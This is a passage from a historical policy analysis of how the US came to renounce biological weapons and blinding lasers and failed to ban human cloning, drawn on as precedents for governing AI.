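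On 11 August the full Senate voted 91 to 0 for an amendment that limited how the military could test, transport, store and deploy these weapons. The military could hold open-air tests only if the defence secretary judged them necessary for national security and the surgeon general found no danger to public health. The Pentagon also had to report its spending to Congress twice a year. Laird had endorsed the amendment shortly before the vote, which Ramsden took as a sign that he knew it would pass. The restrictions became law on 19 November, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970).

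So a cross-party majority had formed in Congress before Nixon's decision, as the precedent view would predict. But senators had voted for safety rules and more disclosure, not to give up a weapon, and they had not distinguished between germs and gas. The most active critics in Congress were mostly Democrats. There is also little sign that the alliance crossed ideological lines. Its organizers were academic scientists, critics of the Vietnam War and legislators worried about secrecy, who already had much in common.

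### The Joint Chiefs on their own

The National Security Council staff wrote in a summary that October that the officials conducting the review had found no coherent government policy on these weapons. The officials also had trouble getting the Pentagon's contribution, which arrived late. According to press reports that Ramsden collected, the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon's representatives at first opposed any reduction in biological weapons. Laird withdrew the Pentagon's paper in late summer, and in October he sent the National Security Council a secret memo recommending that the United States stop producing biological agents.

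This is the clearest case of the Pentagon changing its position, but it changed because the defense secretary overruled his department, and he seems to have done so willingly. On 17 November, the day before the decisive meeting, he told Kissinger by telephone that anyone could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare.

In his paper for the meeting, Kissinger gave Nixon four options. The United States could keep both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, or keep only the incapacitating ones, which make people too ill to fight. It could destroy its weapons but continue research for both attack and defence, or destroy them and limit research to defence and to avoiding technological surprise. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs wanted the last option.

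Supporters of a full arsenal argued that it deterred germ attacks and gave the president another way to respond to one. They said incapacitating germs might also help in an amphibious invasion by weakening the defenders beforehand, and that a stockpile would take a long time to rebuild. Wheeler told the meeting that the factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, but would need two or three years to reopen if it closed.

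Their opponents replied that the United States already had nuclear weapons for deterrence. They also thought biological weapons were too unpredictable to rely on. Incapacitating weapons might work in a surprise attack, but most countries would consider such an attack illegal, and the enemy might escalate.

Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, explained the practical problem with retaliating with germs. He estimated that infections would take perhaps two weeks to develop, and he allowed another two weeks for the retaliation. Nobody knew how the germs would spread or whether they would start an epidemic. If the country needed something between conventional and nuclear weapons, DuBridge thought chemicals would be better. Meselson had made a similar point to the senators in April, saying that the delay made germs unsuitable for the battlefield. The New York Times reported that many people in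 Washington and the universities gave Meselson more credit for the decision than anyone else, and he was a close friend of Kissinger's. He may well have had a large influence, but anyone who had studied the weapons knew about the delay, so DuBridge's argument doesn't show that the point came from Meselson.

Wheeler first said that the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the stockpile and the ability to produce more. He said this was cheap and that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe. After DuBridge had spoken, however, Wheeler conceded that the chiefs did not "feel as strongly" about biological weapons as about chemical ones, and that they would like a minimal defensive research programme. Secretary of State William Rogers soon observed that there wasn't much disagreement. The meeting lasted less than two hours, much of it spent on chemical weapons and tear gas.

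### What Nixon was protecting

Laird gave the fullest explanation of why the Pentagon's civilian leadership wanted to give up biological weapons. "We are falling into a bad trap," he told the meeting. Opponents of biological warfare also turned against chemical warfare, he said, and he thought the country needed chemical weapons to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. He warned that the United States was "on the verge of losing" its chemical capability. He wanted to treat the two kinds of weapon separately and have a plan for selling the new policy to Congress and the public.

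Nixon agreed. His formal decision, NSDM 35, began by replacing the term CBW with two separate terms, "chemical warfare program" and "biological research program". In December, Laird sent other departments a memo complaining that they were still using the old abbreviation.

Nixon also told the meeting that "we need tear gas and will use it", and Attorney General John Mitchell worried that prohibiting it would hamper the police. NSDM 35 committed Nixon to sending the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, but it also directed the State Department and the Pentagon to draft a statement that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides. Nixon could therefore announce a large concession to his critics while continuing to use both in Vietnam, which had provoked many of those critics. Wright considers the decision a compromise in which Nixon gave up the weapons with the least military use.

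In public, Nixon emphasized the danger of the weapons themselves. In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he said that germ warfare could cause global epidemics and affect the health of future generations. This was a weak argument against the weapons the United States actually had. Meselson had told the senators that military planners didn't want an epidemic, so they considered only diseases they believed could not pass from person to person. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the talk of global plagues "a red herring" for the same reason.

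More importantly, the same review says that secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. They added little for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, but if the trials were right, they could be very attractive to a country with none. Han Swyter, a former Pentagon official, made this argument in 1969. He said that if biological weapons spread, poorer countries would gain a cheap means of mass killing, and the United States would lose part of the advantage it got from its expensive conventional and nuclear forces. It was therefore in America's interest to discourage every country from having them, which was hard to do while keeping its own.

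No document shows how much this reasoning influenced Nixon. Ramsden found no direct evidence of its role in the review, and Wright, who thinks it may have been decisive, says the precise reasons remain obscure. The minutes of 18 November say a great deal about keeping chemical weapons and tear gas, and about public relations, but nothing about poor countries acquiring biological weapons. Nixon suggested moving some biological research to the health department, saying that officials would "still get all the information" they needed and that the move "relaxes the scientists". He wanted a positive public statement that showed leadership but had "the national security in mind".

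My reading of the sequence would be too simple if it left out either half.

Without the critics, Laird would have had much less reason to ask for a review or to fear for his chemical weapons. But officials, not the critics, chose what the government gave up, and they picked the weapon that the armed forces would miss least. Ramsden similarly concluded that domestic pressure alone would not have led to a ban on biological weapons.

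Both parties quickly approved once the decision was public. Nixon briefed congressional leaders on the morning of the announcement. He had expected trouble from the Armed Services Committee, but Ramsden found no publicized opposition from the military afterwards. McCarthy's side complained only that Nixon should have banned chemical weapons too. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, wrote a letter praising the decision, and 35 of the 43 Republican senators signed it. Those signatures are evidence that Republicans supported a ban after their own president had announced it, which is much easier than supporting one beforehand.

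The decision only partly succeeded in saving chemical weapons. Mauroni complains that Congress and others kept treating chemical and biological weapons as one subject, and that this badly hindered efforts to modernize the chemical arsenal. According to Wright, the United States kept its existing chemical stockpile but produced no new chemical weapons until December 1987.

### The loophole for toxins

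Nixon's announcement left out toxins, which are poisons made by living things, such as the one that causes botulism. A toxin can't reproduce or infect anyone, so it works like a chemical weapon, but in 1969 the main way to make one in quantity was to grow the organism that produces it. The Pentagon could plausibly have classified toxins as either chemical or biological weapons, and within weeks the New York Times reported that government agencies disagreed about which they were.

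On 31 December Kissinger ordered another study. One of his staff had already told him that the toxin programme was not large and that production was for research only. Even so, officials meeting on 29 January 1970 agreed to reword two of the options so that the United States would reserve the right to produce and stockpile toxins. But on 14 February Nixon renounced toxin weapons as well, explaining that toxin factories would look much like germ factories, so other countries would find it hard to tell what the United States was doing.

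Wright notes that members of Congress had commented extensively on the omission before Nixon closed it. This is probably the best example of critics affecting the scope of the ban. The concession was also easy to make, because there was hardly any programme to lose and an exemption would have undermined the credit Nixon had just earned.

### Britain's draft becomes a treaty

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in August 1968 and presented a revised draft to the disarmament conference in Geneva on 26 August 1969. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty covering chemical weapons as well. Britain's version had a better chance of success because fewer governments would have to give up something they valued, and it avoided the hard question of how to inspect a chemical industry.

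Kissinger reported that none of Nixon's advisers wanted to accept the British draft as it stood, because it had no on-site inspections and relied on investigations after a complaint. He recommended supporting it only in principle. But once Nixon had decided to destroy the American weapons, the United States had very little to lose from an international ban, and it might stop other countries from keeping theirs. When Nixon endorsed the draft's principles in November, he noted that only Canada had supported it so far.

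The negotiations remained stuck until the spring of 1971, when the Soviet Union changed its position and proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Wright thinks Nixon's renunciation may have helped by showing that the United States was willing to negotiate. If so, the American decision helped cause the treaty rather than resulting from one. Negotiators finished the text that September, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It had no system for verifying compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly kept making the weapons.

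James Leonard had led the American delegation in Geneva. In *The U.S. Government's Interpretation of The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, Leonard, Chevrier and Aldis (2002) argued that the American government had consistently read both Nixon's renunciation and the treaty as covering every type of biological weapon, including the incapacitating ones that some officials had wanted to keep in 1969.

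### Why the Senate took so long

Hardly anyone in the Senate opposed the Convention, but the Senate took more than two and a half years to vote on it because of a dispute over tear gas. Nixon had asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol on the understanding that it allowed tear gas and herbicides, and most other governments disagreed with that reading. Only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against a Swedish resolution in the United Nations General Assembly saying that the Protocol covered all chemical agents used in war for their toxic effects on people, animals or plants.

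The Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on the Protocol in March 1971 and then asked the administration to reconsider. Senators who wanted the strongest possible Protocol did not want to endorse an interpretation that would excuse what the United States was doing in Vietnam, and the administration did not want to concede that its forces had been breaking international law. When the Convention reached the Senate in 1972, the committee held it back until the dispute over the Protocol was resolved, so natural supporters of a ban on germ weapons were among those delaying it.

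The compromise came in 1974, under President Gerald Ford, after American troops had left Vietnam. Iklé told the committee, in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, that Ford would keep the existing interpretation of the Protocol but give up most of the disputed uses as national policy. The United States would not be the first to use herbicides in war, except to control plants in and immediately around its own bases. It also would not be the first to use tear gas, except defensively and to save lives. Iklé's examples were controlling rioting prisoners, rescuing downed aircrews, protecting convoys behind the lines, and dealing with attackers hiding behind civilians.

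Each side could accept this without admitting it had been wrong about the law. The committee got nearly all the restraint it wanted, and the administration never had to say the Protocol required it.

Fred Iklé also had to explain why the United States should join a Convention it couldn't verify. His first reason was that biological weapons had dubious military use, so verification was "therefore less important". He added that the weapons were morally repugnant, and that without a treaty, fear of what others were doing could push biological research into secrecy. But he warned senators not to treat the Convention as a precedent for agreements where these special conditions did not apply. His argument for accepting weak verification relied on the weapons' dubious military use, so it would not cover a superintelligence with great military value.

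Ratification had become somewhat urgent by then. The Convention could not take effect until the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all ratified it. Britain had completed its parliamentary procedures, the Soviet Union had promised to ratify by the end of the year, and 110 countries had signed. The United States had already destroyed its stockpile and converted its factories. Iklé pointed out that refusing to ratify would only leave other countries with no legal duty to give up what the United States had already given up.

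The Senate approved the Convention 90–0 on 16 December 1974, according to Voteview. By then the United States had already given up biological weapons, and the Senate's dispute with two administrations was over.

### Making the ban a crime

The Convention bound its member governments and required each to prohibit the weapons within its own territory, but for fifteen years the United States had no specific criminal law against a private citizen making one. Congress then passed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which made it a federal crime to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. The maximum penalty was life in prison.

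Herb Kohl, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, sponsored the Senate bill. A subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the House version on 1 May 1990 (*Biological Weapons Act of 1989; Inter-American Convention on International Commercial Arbitration*, 1990). Robert Kastenmeier, another Wisconsin Democrat and a senior member of the committee, had written to President Johnson in 1965 asking him to take control of chemical and biological weapons away from the military. Francis Boyle, the law professor who drafted the legislation, has said that both chambers approved it unanimously. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed it in May 1990.

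The Act matters for the comparison with AI because it is the part of this ban that applies to private laboratories and companies. It was also the easiest part to pass, because no American company was selling biological weapons and the Act left legitimate research alone by making the crime depend on intent to use the agent as a weapon.

### Whether it took a hawk

Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist, and people often say that only someone like him could have opened relations with China, because nobody could accuse him of being naive about communism. He may have had the same advantage when he gave up biological weapons. A dovish president who destroyed an entire class of weapons without getting anything from the Soviet Union in return might have faced much more suspicion.

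Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the general idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). In survey experiments, they asked Americans to judge a hypothetical president's policy towards a foreign rival, and varied whether the president had a reputation as a hawk or a dove. Hawks lost less political support for being conciliatory. Respondents had more confidence in a hawk's peace initiative, and they tended to see a hawk who attempted one as a moderate. Hawks had this advantage whether the initiative succeeded or failed.

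Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, they could separate the effect of a president's reputation from everything else that differs between real presidents. We can't do that for Nixon, because we can't observe how 1969 would have gone under his Democratic opponent, Hubert Humphrey. But the respondents were members of the public reacting to a peace initiative, whereas Nixon made his decision in private and then had to satisfy generals and senators, whom public opinion would have affected only indirectly. The Javits letter fits the theory, because Republican senators may have trusted Nixon where they would have doubted Humphrey, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that few of them cared about the weapons.

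*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argues that dovish presidents can also get arms control treaties approved, but have to make bigger concessions, such as promising sceptical senators extra defence spending. The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't fit this pattern very well. Two Republican administrations did make concessions to get it ratified, but the senators they had to satisfy were critics of the Vietnam War, and the administrations promised them to use less tear gas and fewer herbicides.

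## How the Pentagon came to accept a ban on blinding lasers

The Pentagon gave up biological weapons easily because few of its officials thought the weapons had much military use. Blinding lasers look like a harder case because the Army awarded a contract for a rifle-mounted one on 31 August 1995. The next day Secretary of Defense William Perry prohibited lasers designed to blind, and by mid-October the Pentagon had cancelled the weapon and 44 countries had agreed to a treaty. Either a coalition had persuaded the Pentagon's leaders to give up the weapon, or they had never much wanted it and the contract is a misleading sign of their interest.

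### Two decades of indifference

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). Government experts discussed laser weapons at two conferences in the mid-1970s, but some thought the weapons were unlikely to arrive soon, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against soldiers' eyes was illegal. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who later took part in the negotiations, says that a few states with an interest in the weapons objected and most of the others considered them science fiction. Sweden then raised the matter twice at the United Nations and met the same indifference.

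The ICRC began searching military journals for signs that anyone was developing blinding lasers. It found enough to call four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At one meeting, the experts studied the lasers and what they do to the eye. At another, they compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban said it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him.

American military lawyers took this position in a 1988 Army opinion, concluding that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful and that the injury was "more humane" than those from comparable weapons. Peters replied that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, while soldiers with burned retinas never do. Human Rights Watch added that an army would probably go on to shoot the soldiers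 it had blinded, so the laser would make killing easier rather than replace it.

The last meeting, in April 1991, was attended by 37 officials from 22 countries, all acting in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited the weapon, but the great majority wanted a new rule.

Governments took longer to persuade. The opportunity came when France, after a public outcry over landmines, requested a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Sweden pressed hard to keep the agenda open to new protocols, while most governments worried that discussing lasers would distract from mines. Support then grew quickly. Twelve of the 13 countries that spoke about lasers at a preparatory meeting in August 1994 favoured a ban, and by January 1995, 25 countries did.

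The United States was the only country to oppose having a protocol at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties it would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". When three members of Congress asked President Clinton to support a ban, he wrote back in February that the subject risked diverting attention from landmines. Peters found this unconvincing because all three were leading campaigners against landmines.

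### Who campaigned for the ban

The ICRC had been recruiting allies since September 1994, when it published a short brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union, two veterans' organizations and the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi joined its call for a ban. On 29 June 1995 the European Parliament voted 247 to 3, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution supporting a ban. But most of the resolution was about landmines, so the margin is a poor measure of how strongly members felt about lasers.

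Human Rights Watch did most to expose the American programmes. Its report *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons*, published in May 1995, named ten of them, most of which were unknown to the public and to most of Congress. Two months earlier, an assistant secretary of defense had told two legislators that the department had only two such systems. The Army's Laser Countermeasure System, a laser mounted on an M16 rifle, was the closest to production.

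That spring a Chinese state company, Norinco, also offered a portable laser for sale at an arms fair. Its sales leaflet said a major use was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Doswald-Beck thinks this news helped the campaign, because officials in many countries still believed such weapons were a long way off.

Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont and Representatives Lane Evans of Illinois and Ronald Dellums of California led the effort in Congress. All three were Democrats, at a time when Republicans controlled both chambers. On 31 July, at the urging of Leahy and Evans, a larger group of members wrote to Perry to ask for a policy against deliberate blinding. Human Rights Watch counted 48 signatories, while Arkin and Doswald-Beck both counted 51. Either count is less than a tenth of the 535 members of Congress. Neither Arkin nor Doswald-Beck gives a party breakdown, so the letter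 doesn't show that congressional support was bipartisan.

The coalition outside Congress was more varied than the one that had attacked chemical and biological weapons in 1969, mainly because it included veterans, who could argue that a ban would protect American troops. *Laser Warfare's Blinding Effect*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor that August, noted that the Veterans' Administration could care for only 1,000 blinded veterans at a time and already had nearly 1,500 waiting. The Blinded Veterans Association passed its resolution on 26 August, six days before Perry's announcement. By then the Pentagon had been reviewing its policy for weeks, so the resolution probably came too late to matter much, though Perry may have known the veterans' views earlier.

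### Perry overrules the Army

Some officers had doubts before the campaign reached the newspapers. In January 1995 American forces took experimental lasers to Somalia to help cover the withdrawal of United Nations troops. Their commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, prohibited using the lasers to dazzle or temporarily blind people. A senior defence official told the New York Times that "we had some qualms" because the military had so little experience with the lasers.

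Arkin says the Pentagon reviewed its policy after this episode. Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage that followed and further contacts with the ICRC. These accounts are compatible, but both were written by people who had worked for the ban. Arkin and Peters were consultants to Human Rights Watch, and Doswald-Beck worked for the ICRC. They were well placed to know what happened, but they also had some reason to think their own side had caused it.

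Arkin describes the debate inside the Pentagon that summer as intense and often emotional. In June, while the review was under way, the Army decided to go ahead with a first batch of its rifle laser. But Perry came out against blinding lasers in his statement of 1 September, and General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, personally agreed to the statement.

At first it was unclear whether Perry had given anything up. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published that month, complained that the wording seemed to allow every existing American programme to continue. The Army read the policy the same way and said it would continue with the rifle laser because the weapon's purpose was to disable gunsights and other optics. The Special Operations Command was more cautious and withdrew a laser gun called the Dazer, of which only two existed, according to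 the Associated Press report *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (Roanoke Times, 1995). Leahy told the Senate on 29 September that the new policy was an important step but not enough, because a soldier could use almost any laser to destroy eyesight (Congressional Record, 1995).

On 5 October Deputy Secretary John White ordered the Army to cancel the weapon. General Ronald Griffith, the Army's vice chief of staff, obeyed but wrote back that it was "fully consistent" with Pentagon policy and the law of war. The Pentagon announced the cancellation on 12 October, while its diplomats were in Vienna finishing the treaty.

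### How much anyone wanted the weapon

Jan Lodal, a deputy under secretary of defense, explained the reversal to the Washington Post by saying that blinding was something "many people were uncomfortable with" and for which there were "no ascertainable military requirements". The newspaper also reported that Perry had found little support among senior officers for blinding as a way of fighting. The Pentagon had conceded to Leahy that it had no requirement for weapons that destroy eyesight, even while it strongly opposed a ban. Its reasons were hard to reconcile, since officials told him both that a ban was unnecessary because nobody planned to develop the weapons and that the weapons already existed.

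The Army had good technical reasons for its lack of enthusiasm. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and smoke and dust weaken it. A soldier firing an invisible beam can't easily tell whether it has reached an eye, or how far it missed, while a rifleman can usually see whether he has hit someone. The Army already had long-range guided weapons that did more damage. After two decades of work, it had not fully fielded any laser weapon, and it had not yet written tactics for the one it was about to buy.

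But the Army had kept trying all that time. Human Rights Watch cites estimates that the United States spent more than $400 million on these lasers. Army studies in the early 1980s called them "highly effective force multipliers", meaning they would make other weapons more effective. The Marine Corps ranked such a laser fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat. Human Rights Watch reported that the August contract was worth $16.8 million for 50 weapons and 25 training units, while the Associated Press reported $12 million for 20 weapons. The Army hoped to buy about 2,500 eventually, at $85,000 to $100,000 each.

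The Pentagon's definition of the weapon allowed Lodal to say that there was no requirement for blinding. Officially, the Army wanted a device to jam or destroy optical equipment, and blinding was a side effect. No programme had blinding as its stated mission, so no office had to defend it when Perry asked. In practice, the two purposes were hard to separate. Human Rights Watch argued that the weapon worked against ordinary binoculars or a gunsight only by damaging the eye behind them. So there was demand for the rifle laser, even if nobody would say they wanted it to blind people.

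That demand was fairly weak, however. The $400 million was spread over twenty years, which comes to about $20 million a year for the whole family of weapons. The Army had spent only $23 million on the rifle laser when it lost the programme, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. Congress did not save the programme either, though it protected other lasers that autumn. Laser Focus World's *Clinton's blind eye benefits lasers and electro-optics* (1996) reported that the 1996 defence spending bill gave $35 million to a laser test site that Clinton had wanted to wind down. On blinding weapons, the article mentions only that a Senate subcommittee urged better eye protection for troops, without setting aside any money for it.

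The lasers were no more useful in January, when the United States opposed a protocol, than in September, when it supported one, so low demand doesn't explain the timing. In between, campaigners had publicized the programmes, China had put a rival weapon on sale, and the Vienna conference was close enough to force a decision. Most likely, the campaign made Perry examine a policy that no senior official had looked at closely, and he found few people willing to defend it.

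Perry also had a military reason to change course. American commanders had worried for years about other countries' lasers, and in 1987 the Reagan administration had condemned the Soviet Union for its ability to build them. The Marine Corps warned that its troops risked permanent blindness whenever they looked towards an enemy through binoculars. When the Pentagon announced the cancellation, its spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said the country had a chance to "stop a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon". A country whose soldiers depend heavily on sights and binoculars may well gain more from a ban than it loses.

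Part of the armed forces wanted the weapon and objected to losing it, so this was not simply a case of governments banning something useless. But the weapon's supporters answered to Perry, who could cancel it without asking Congress. A technology would have been much harder to stop if it had defenders outside the government or if the defense secretary considered it essential.

### What the protocol prohibits, and who got their way

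In his September statement, Perry called some lasers "absolutely vital" to a modern military, and nobody in Vienna tried to ban range-finders or targeting lasers. Most of the argument was about where to draw the line between those lasers and a blinding weapon.

Article 1 prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision". Both phrases came from Perry's policy. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by giving the weapon a second function. The Americans said they meant to cover weapons with several functions, and the ICRC pressed them to put this in writing. The final text therefore applies whether blinding is a weapon's "sole combat function" or one of several. This was probably the ICRC's most important success in the negotiations.

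The United States won the argument over "unenhanced vision". The phrase covers anyone looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses, but not a soldier looking through binoculars or a telescopic sight, who is in the most danger. The eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, making it roughly 100,000 times more intense, and binoculars collect even more light.

Article 1 also prohibits transferring the weapons to anyone, including armed groups. Austria proposed this, and several sceptical delegations accepted it after consulting their governments. Ten countries wanted to ban production too. Four countries objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The chairman, Wolfgang Hoffmann of Germany, also thought a production ban would require intrusive checks, and the negotiators left it out.

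Article 2 requires countries to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding people with any laser system, including by training their troops. This is much weaker than the draft that delegates brought to Vienna, which would have prohibited using any laser to blind people "as a method of warfare". Most countries would have accepted that rule, but Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder could be charged with a war crime. Germany answered that governments should worry more about their own soldiers being blinded. The Americans also disliked the phrase "method of warfare", which had caused them difficulty in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

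Delegates tried several compromises. Germany suggested prohibiting orders to blind people, but China objected that this would not cover a soldier who acted on his own initiative. A few delegations finally settled the wording in private on the evening of 3 October. It placed the duty on governments, as Britain and the United States had wanted, rather than on individual soldiers.

Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military lasers. Almost everyone accepted this in principle, since armies used laser range-finders every day. But during the same private talks, negotiators added that legitimate uses include lasers aimed at optical equipment. Peters and Arkin both consider this a serious loophole. Doswald-Beck reads it more narrowly, arguing that the exemption shouldn't cover a beam fired at a pair of binoculars, because it does nothing to the binoculars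 and directly blinds the person holding them.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what most people can see at 200. An eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna explained that this scale measures blurring, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina, and he recommended defining blindness without a number. A few delegations insisted on a number so that they could tell whether someone had broken the rule. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have counted fewer injuries as blindness, but failed to get it adopted.

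Austria also proposed a clause on consulting about compliance, and India strongly supported it, but delegates ran out of time. They agreed that the protocol should cover civil wars too, but left this out of the text because they had planned to copy the wording from a revised landmines protocol, and the landmine talks collapsed.

Fifteen countries said the protocol was less strict than they had wanted, but they accepted it because the conference worked by consensus and a single determined opponent could have blocked everything. No member of the coalition risked losing the agreement by holding out for a stronger text. The protocol required the United States to give up very little, because it arguably permits the rifle laser that the Army had wanted to build. The Pentagon cancelled that laser anyway, so in this case its policy went further than the treaty required.

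The coalition helped again when lawyers began to interpret the text. In a preliminary analysis of 1 November 1995, Army lawyers argued that the conference had outlawed only mass blinding, not the blinding of an individual enemy soldier. Leahy and Evans wrote to Perry the following April that this reading would make the protocol "meaningless". Perry agreed with them in May, replying that the ban protected individuals as well. He added that although the protocol allowed research and production, he had no intention of spending money on weapons the country could not use.

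### From Clinton to the Senate vote

Clinton sent the protocol to the Senate in January 1997 and said that the United States would follow it in the meantime. His delegation had already promised to do so "at all times", not only in wars between countries. The protocol came into force for its first members on 30 July 1998. The day before, in *HRW questions US laser programs blinding laser weapon ban becomes international law* (1998), Human Rights Watch accused the Pentagon of developing "dazzling" lasers that might be blinding weapons under another name.

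George W. Bush's administration also supported ratification, so by 2008 presidents of both parties had backed the ban. The full Senate voted on the protocol for the first time that September, 13 years after Perry cancelled the weapon, and gave its consent without a roll call.

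## Why Congress agreed that cloned babies should be banned and passed no law

The diplomats who banned blinding lasers accepted a weaker text than many of them wanted because the alternative was no treaty. A few years later, Congress faced a similar choice over human cloning and passed no law. Almost nobody in Washington defended making cloned babies. In a Gallup poll of May 2001, cited in National Journal's *What Cloning Has Wrought* (2001), 89 percent of Americans said that cloning humans should not be allowed. Members of Congress introduced twelve cloning bills in 2001 and 2002, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Legislative Updates*. Seven dealt only with reproductive cloning, while the other five also covered research cloning, which involves no pregnancy. None became law, mainly because members disagreed over research cloning.

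### Dolly and the first attempt

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within weeks President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning. His order did not cover privately funded laboratories, so the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* calls it largely symbolic. A federal bioethics commission then concluded unanimously that trying to clone a child would be "unacceptably dangerous to the fetus". It recommended a law with an expiry date, so that Congress would have to review the science again.

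Senators introduced two rival bills in February 1998. Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy, both Democrats, wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. Three Republicans, Christopher Bond, Bill Frist and Trent Lott, wanted to ban the creation of any cloned human embryo. A week later the Republicans tried to force a vote on their bill and got 42 of the 60 votes they needed, with 54 senators against. All 42 were Republicans who opposed abortion.

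Even in 1998, some people who officially supported a narrow ban were content with no ban. The biotechnology industry had fought the Republican bill. Seachrist reported for the industry newsletter BioWorld that the industry's trade association thought no law was necessary, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already intended to regulate attempts to clone people. The association said it would prefer something like the Feinstein–Kennedy bill if there had to be a law, but once the Republican bill had failed, the industry did nothing to help pass the Feinstein–Kennedy bill. Kennedy told the Senate there was no hurry, because "No reputable scientist wants to clone human beings".

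That position became harder to defend in the winter of 2000–01, when several scientists and the leader of a religious sect announced that they were working on cloning people. Members of both chambers introduced new bills that spring.

### The alliance against all human cloning

Anti-abortion groups, most prominently the National Right to Life Committee and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, objected to research cloning because scientists destroy the embryo to get its stem cells. The Committee called the narrow ban a "clone and kill" bill because it would let scientists create any number of embryos as long as none was placed in a womb.

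Their allies on the left had other reasons. Judy Norsigian ran the Boston Women's Health Book Collective, which wrote the feminist health guide *Our Bodies, Ourselves*. She supported abortion rights and research on stem cells from ordinary embryos, but thought scientists could develop cloning only through "mass experimentation on women and children". Stuart Newman, a cell biologist on the board of the left-wing Council for Responsible Genetics, worried about a trade in eggs and embryos. He argued that the right to end a pregnancy did not include a right to choose the next generation's traits. Jeremy Rifkin, a veteran campaigner against biotechnology, feared that companies would use embryo cloning to develop a commercial form of eugenics. He gathered 64 progressive politicians, academics and activists behind a ban on both kinds of cloning, according to his own organization's page, *Anti-Cloning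 Initiative* (Foundation on Economic Trends, 2021).

The two wings shared at least one argument. Research cloning would need many human eggs, and Richard Doerflinger, a spokesman for the bishops, warned in National Catholic Register's *Senate Gearing Up for a Battle Over Human Cloning* that collecting them was risky for women. Norsigian and Rifkin also warned of this risk.

The coalition crossed ideological lines, but its left-wing half was small and isolated. Many liberal women's groups refused to work with opponents of abortion, and Katha Pollitt, a columnist for The Nation, called Norsigian's fears "nutty". One supporter of a ban told National Journal that "when the Religious Right comes out, Democrats get scared". Rifkin predicted in The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics* that biotechnology would break up the old party loyalties, but conceded that neither wing was entirely comfortable with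 the other. The press may also have exaggerated the alliance. According to The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition*, a New York Times story about left and right joining forces was based on the signatures Rifkin had collected.

The allies also wanted somewhat different laws. Anti-abortion groups and Rifkin wanted a permanent ban on both reproductive and research cloning. Norsigian wanted a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and a five-year moratorium on research cloning. Brent Blackwelder of Friends of the Earth also asked for a moratorium, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute. In *Scientific Impact on Coloning Ban*, Kimbrell (2002) spoke for a group of environmental, consumer and women's health organizations and described a moratorium as the least they would accept.

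This difference did not split them in the House. Norsigian and Newman (2001) defended the permanent ban on both kinds in *Ban Human Cloning Right Now*, a month after testifying for it. They accepted more than they had asked for, presumably because they worried less about a law that went too far than about having no law.

### The alliance for research cloning

A patient's immune system usually attacks transplanted cells from another person. Scientists hoped to avoid this by cloning an embryo from one of the patient's own cells, taking stem cells from it and growing them into replacement tissue. A child with diabetes, for example, might receive insulin-producing cells that carried the child's own DNA.

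Supporters of the broad ban often pointed out that nobody had yet treated a patient this way. But the hope of treatments led the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation, the Parkinson's Action Network, the Association of American Medical Colleges and the Biotechnology Industry Organization, which had more than 1,000 members, to defend research cloning. These groups were better organized than the left-wing opponents of cloning. Unlike the Army's rifle laser, research cloning had many sympathetic defenders outside the government, and no official could order them to stop lobbying.

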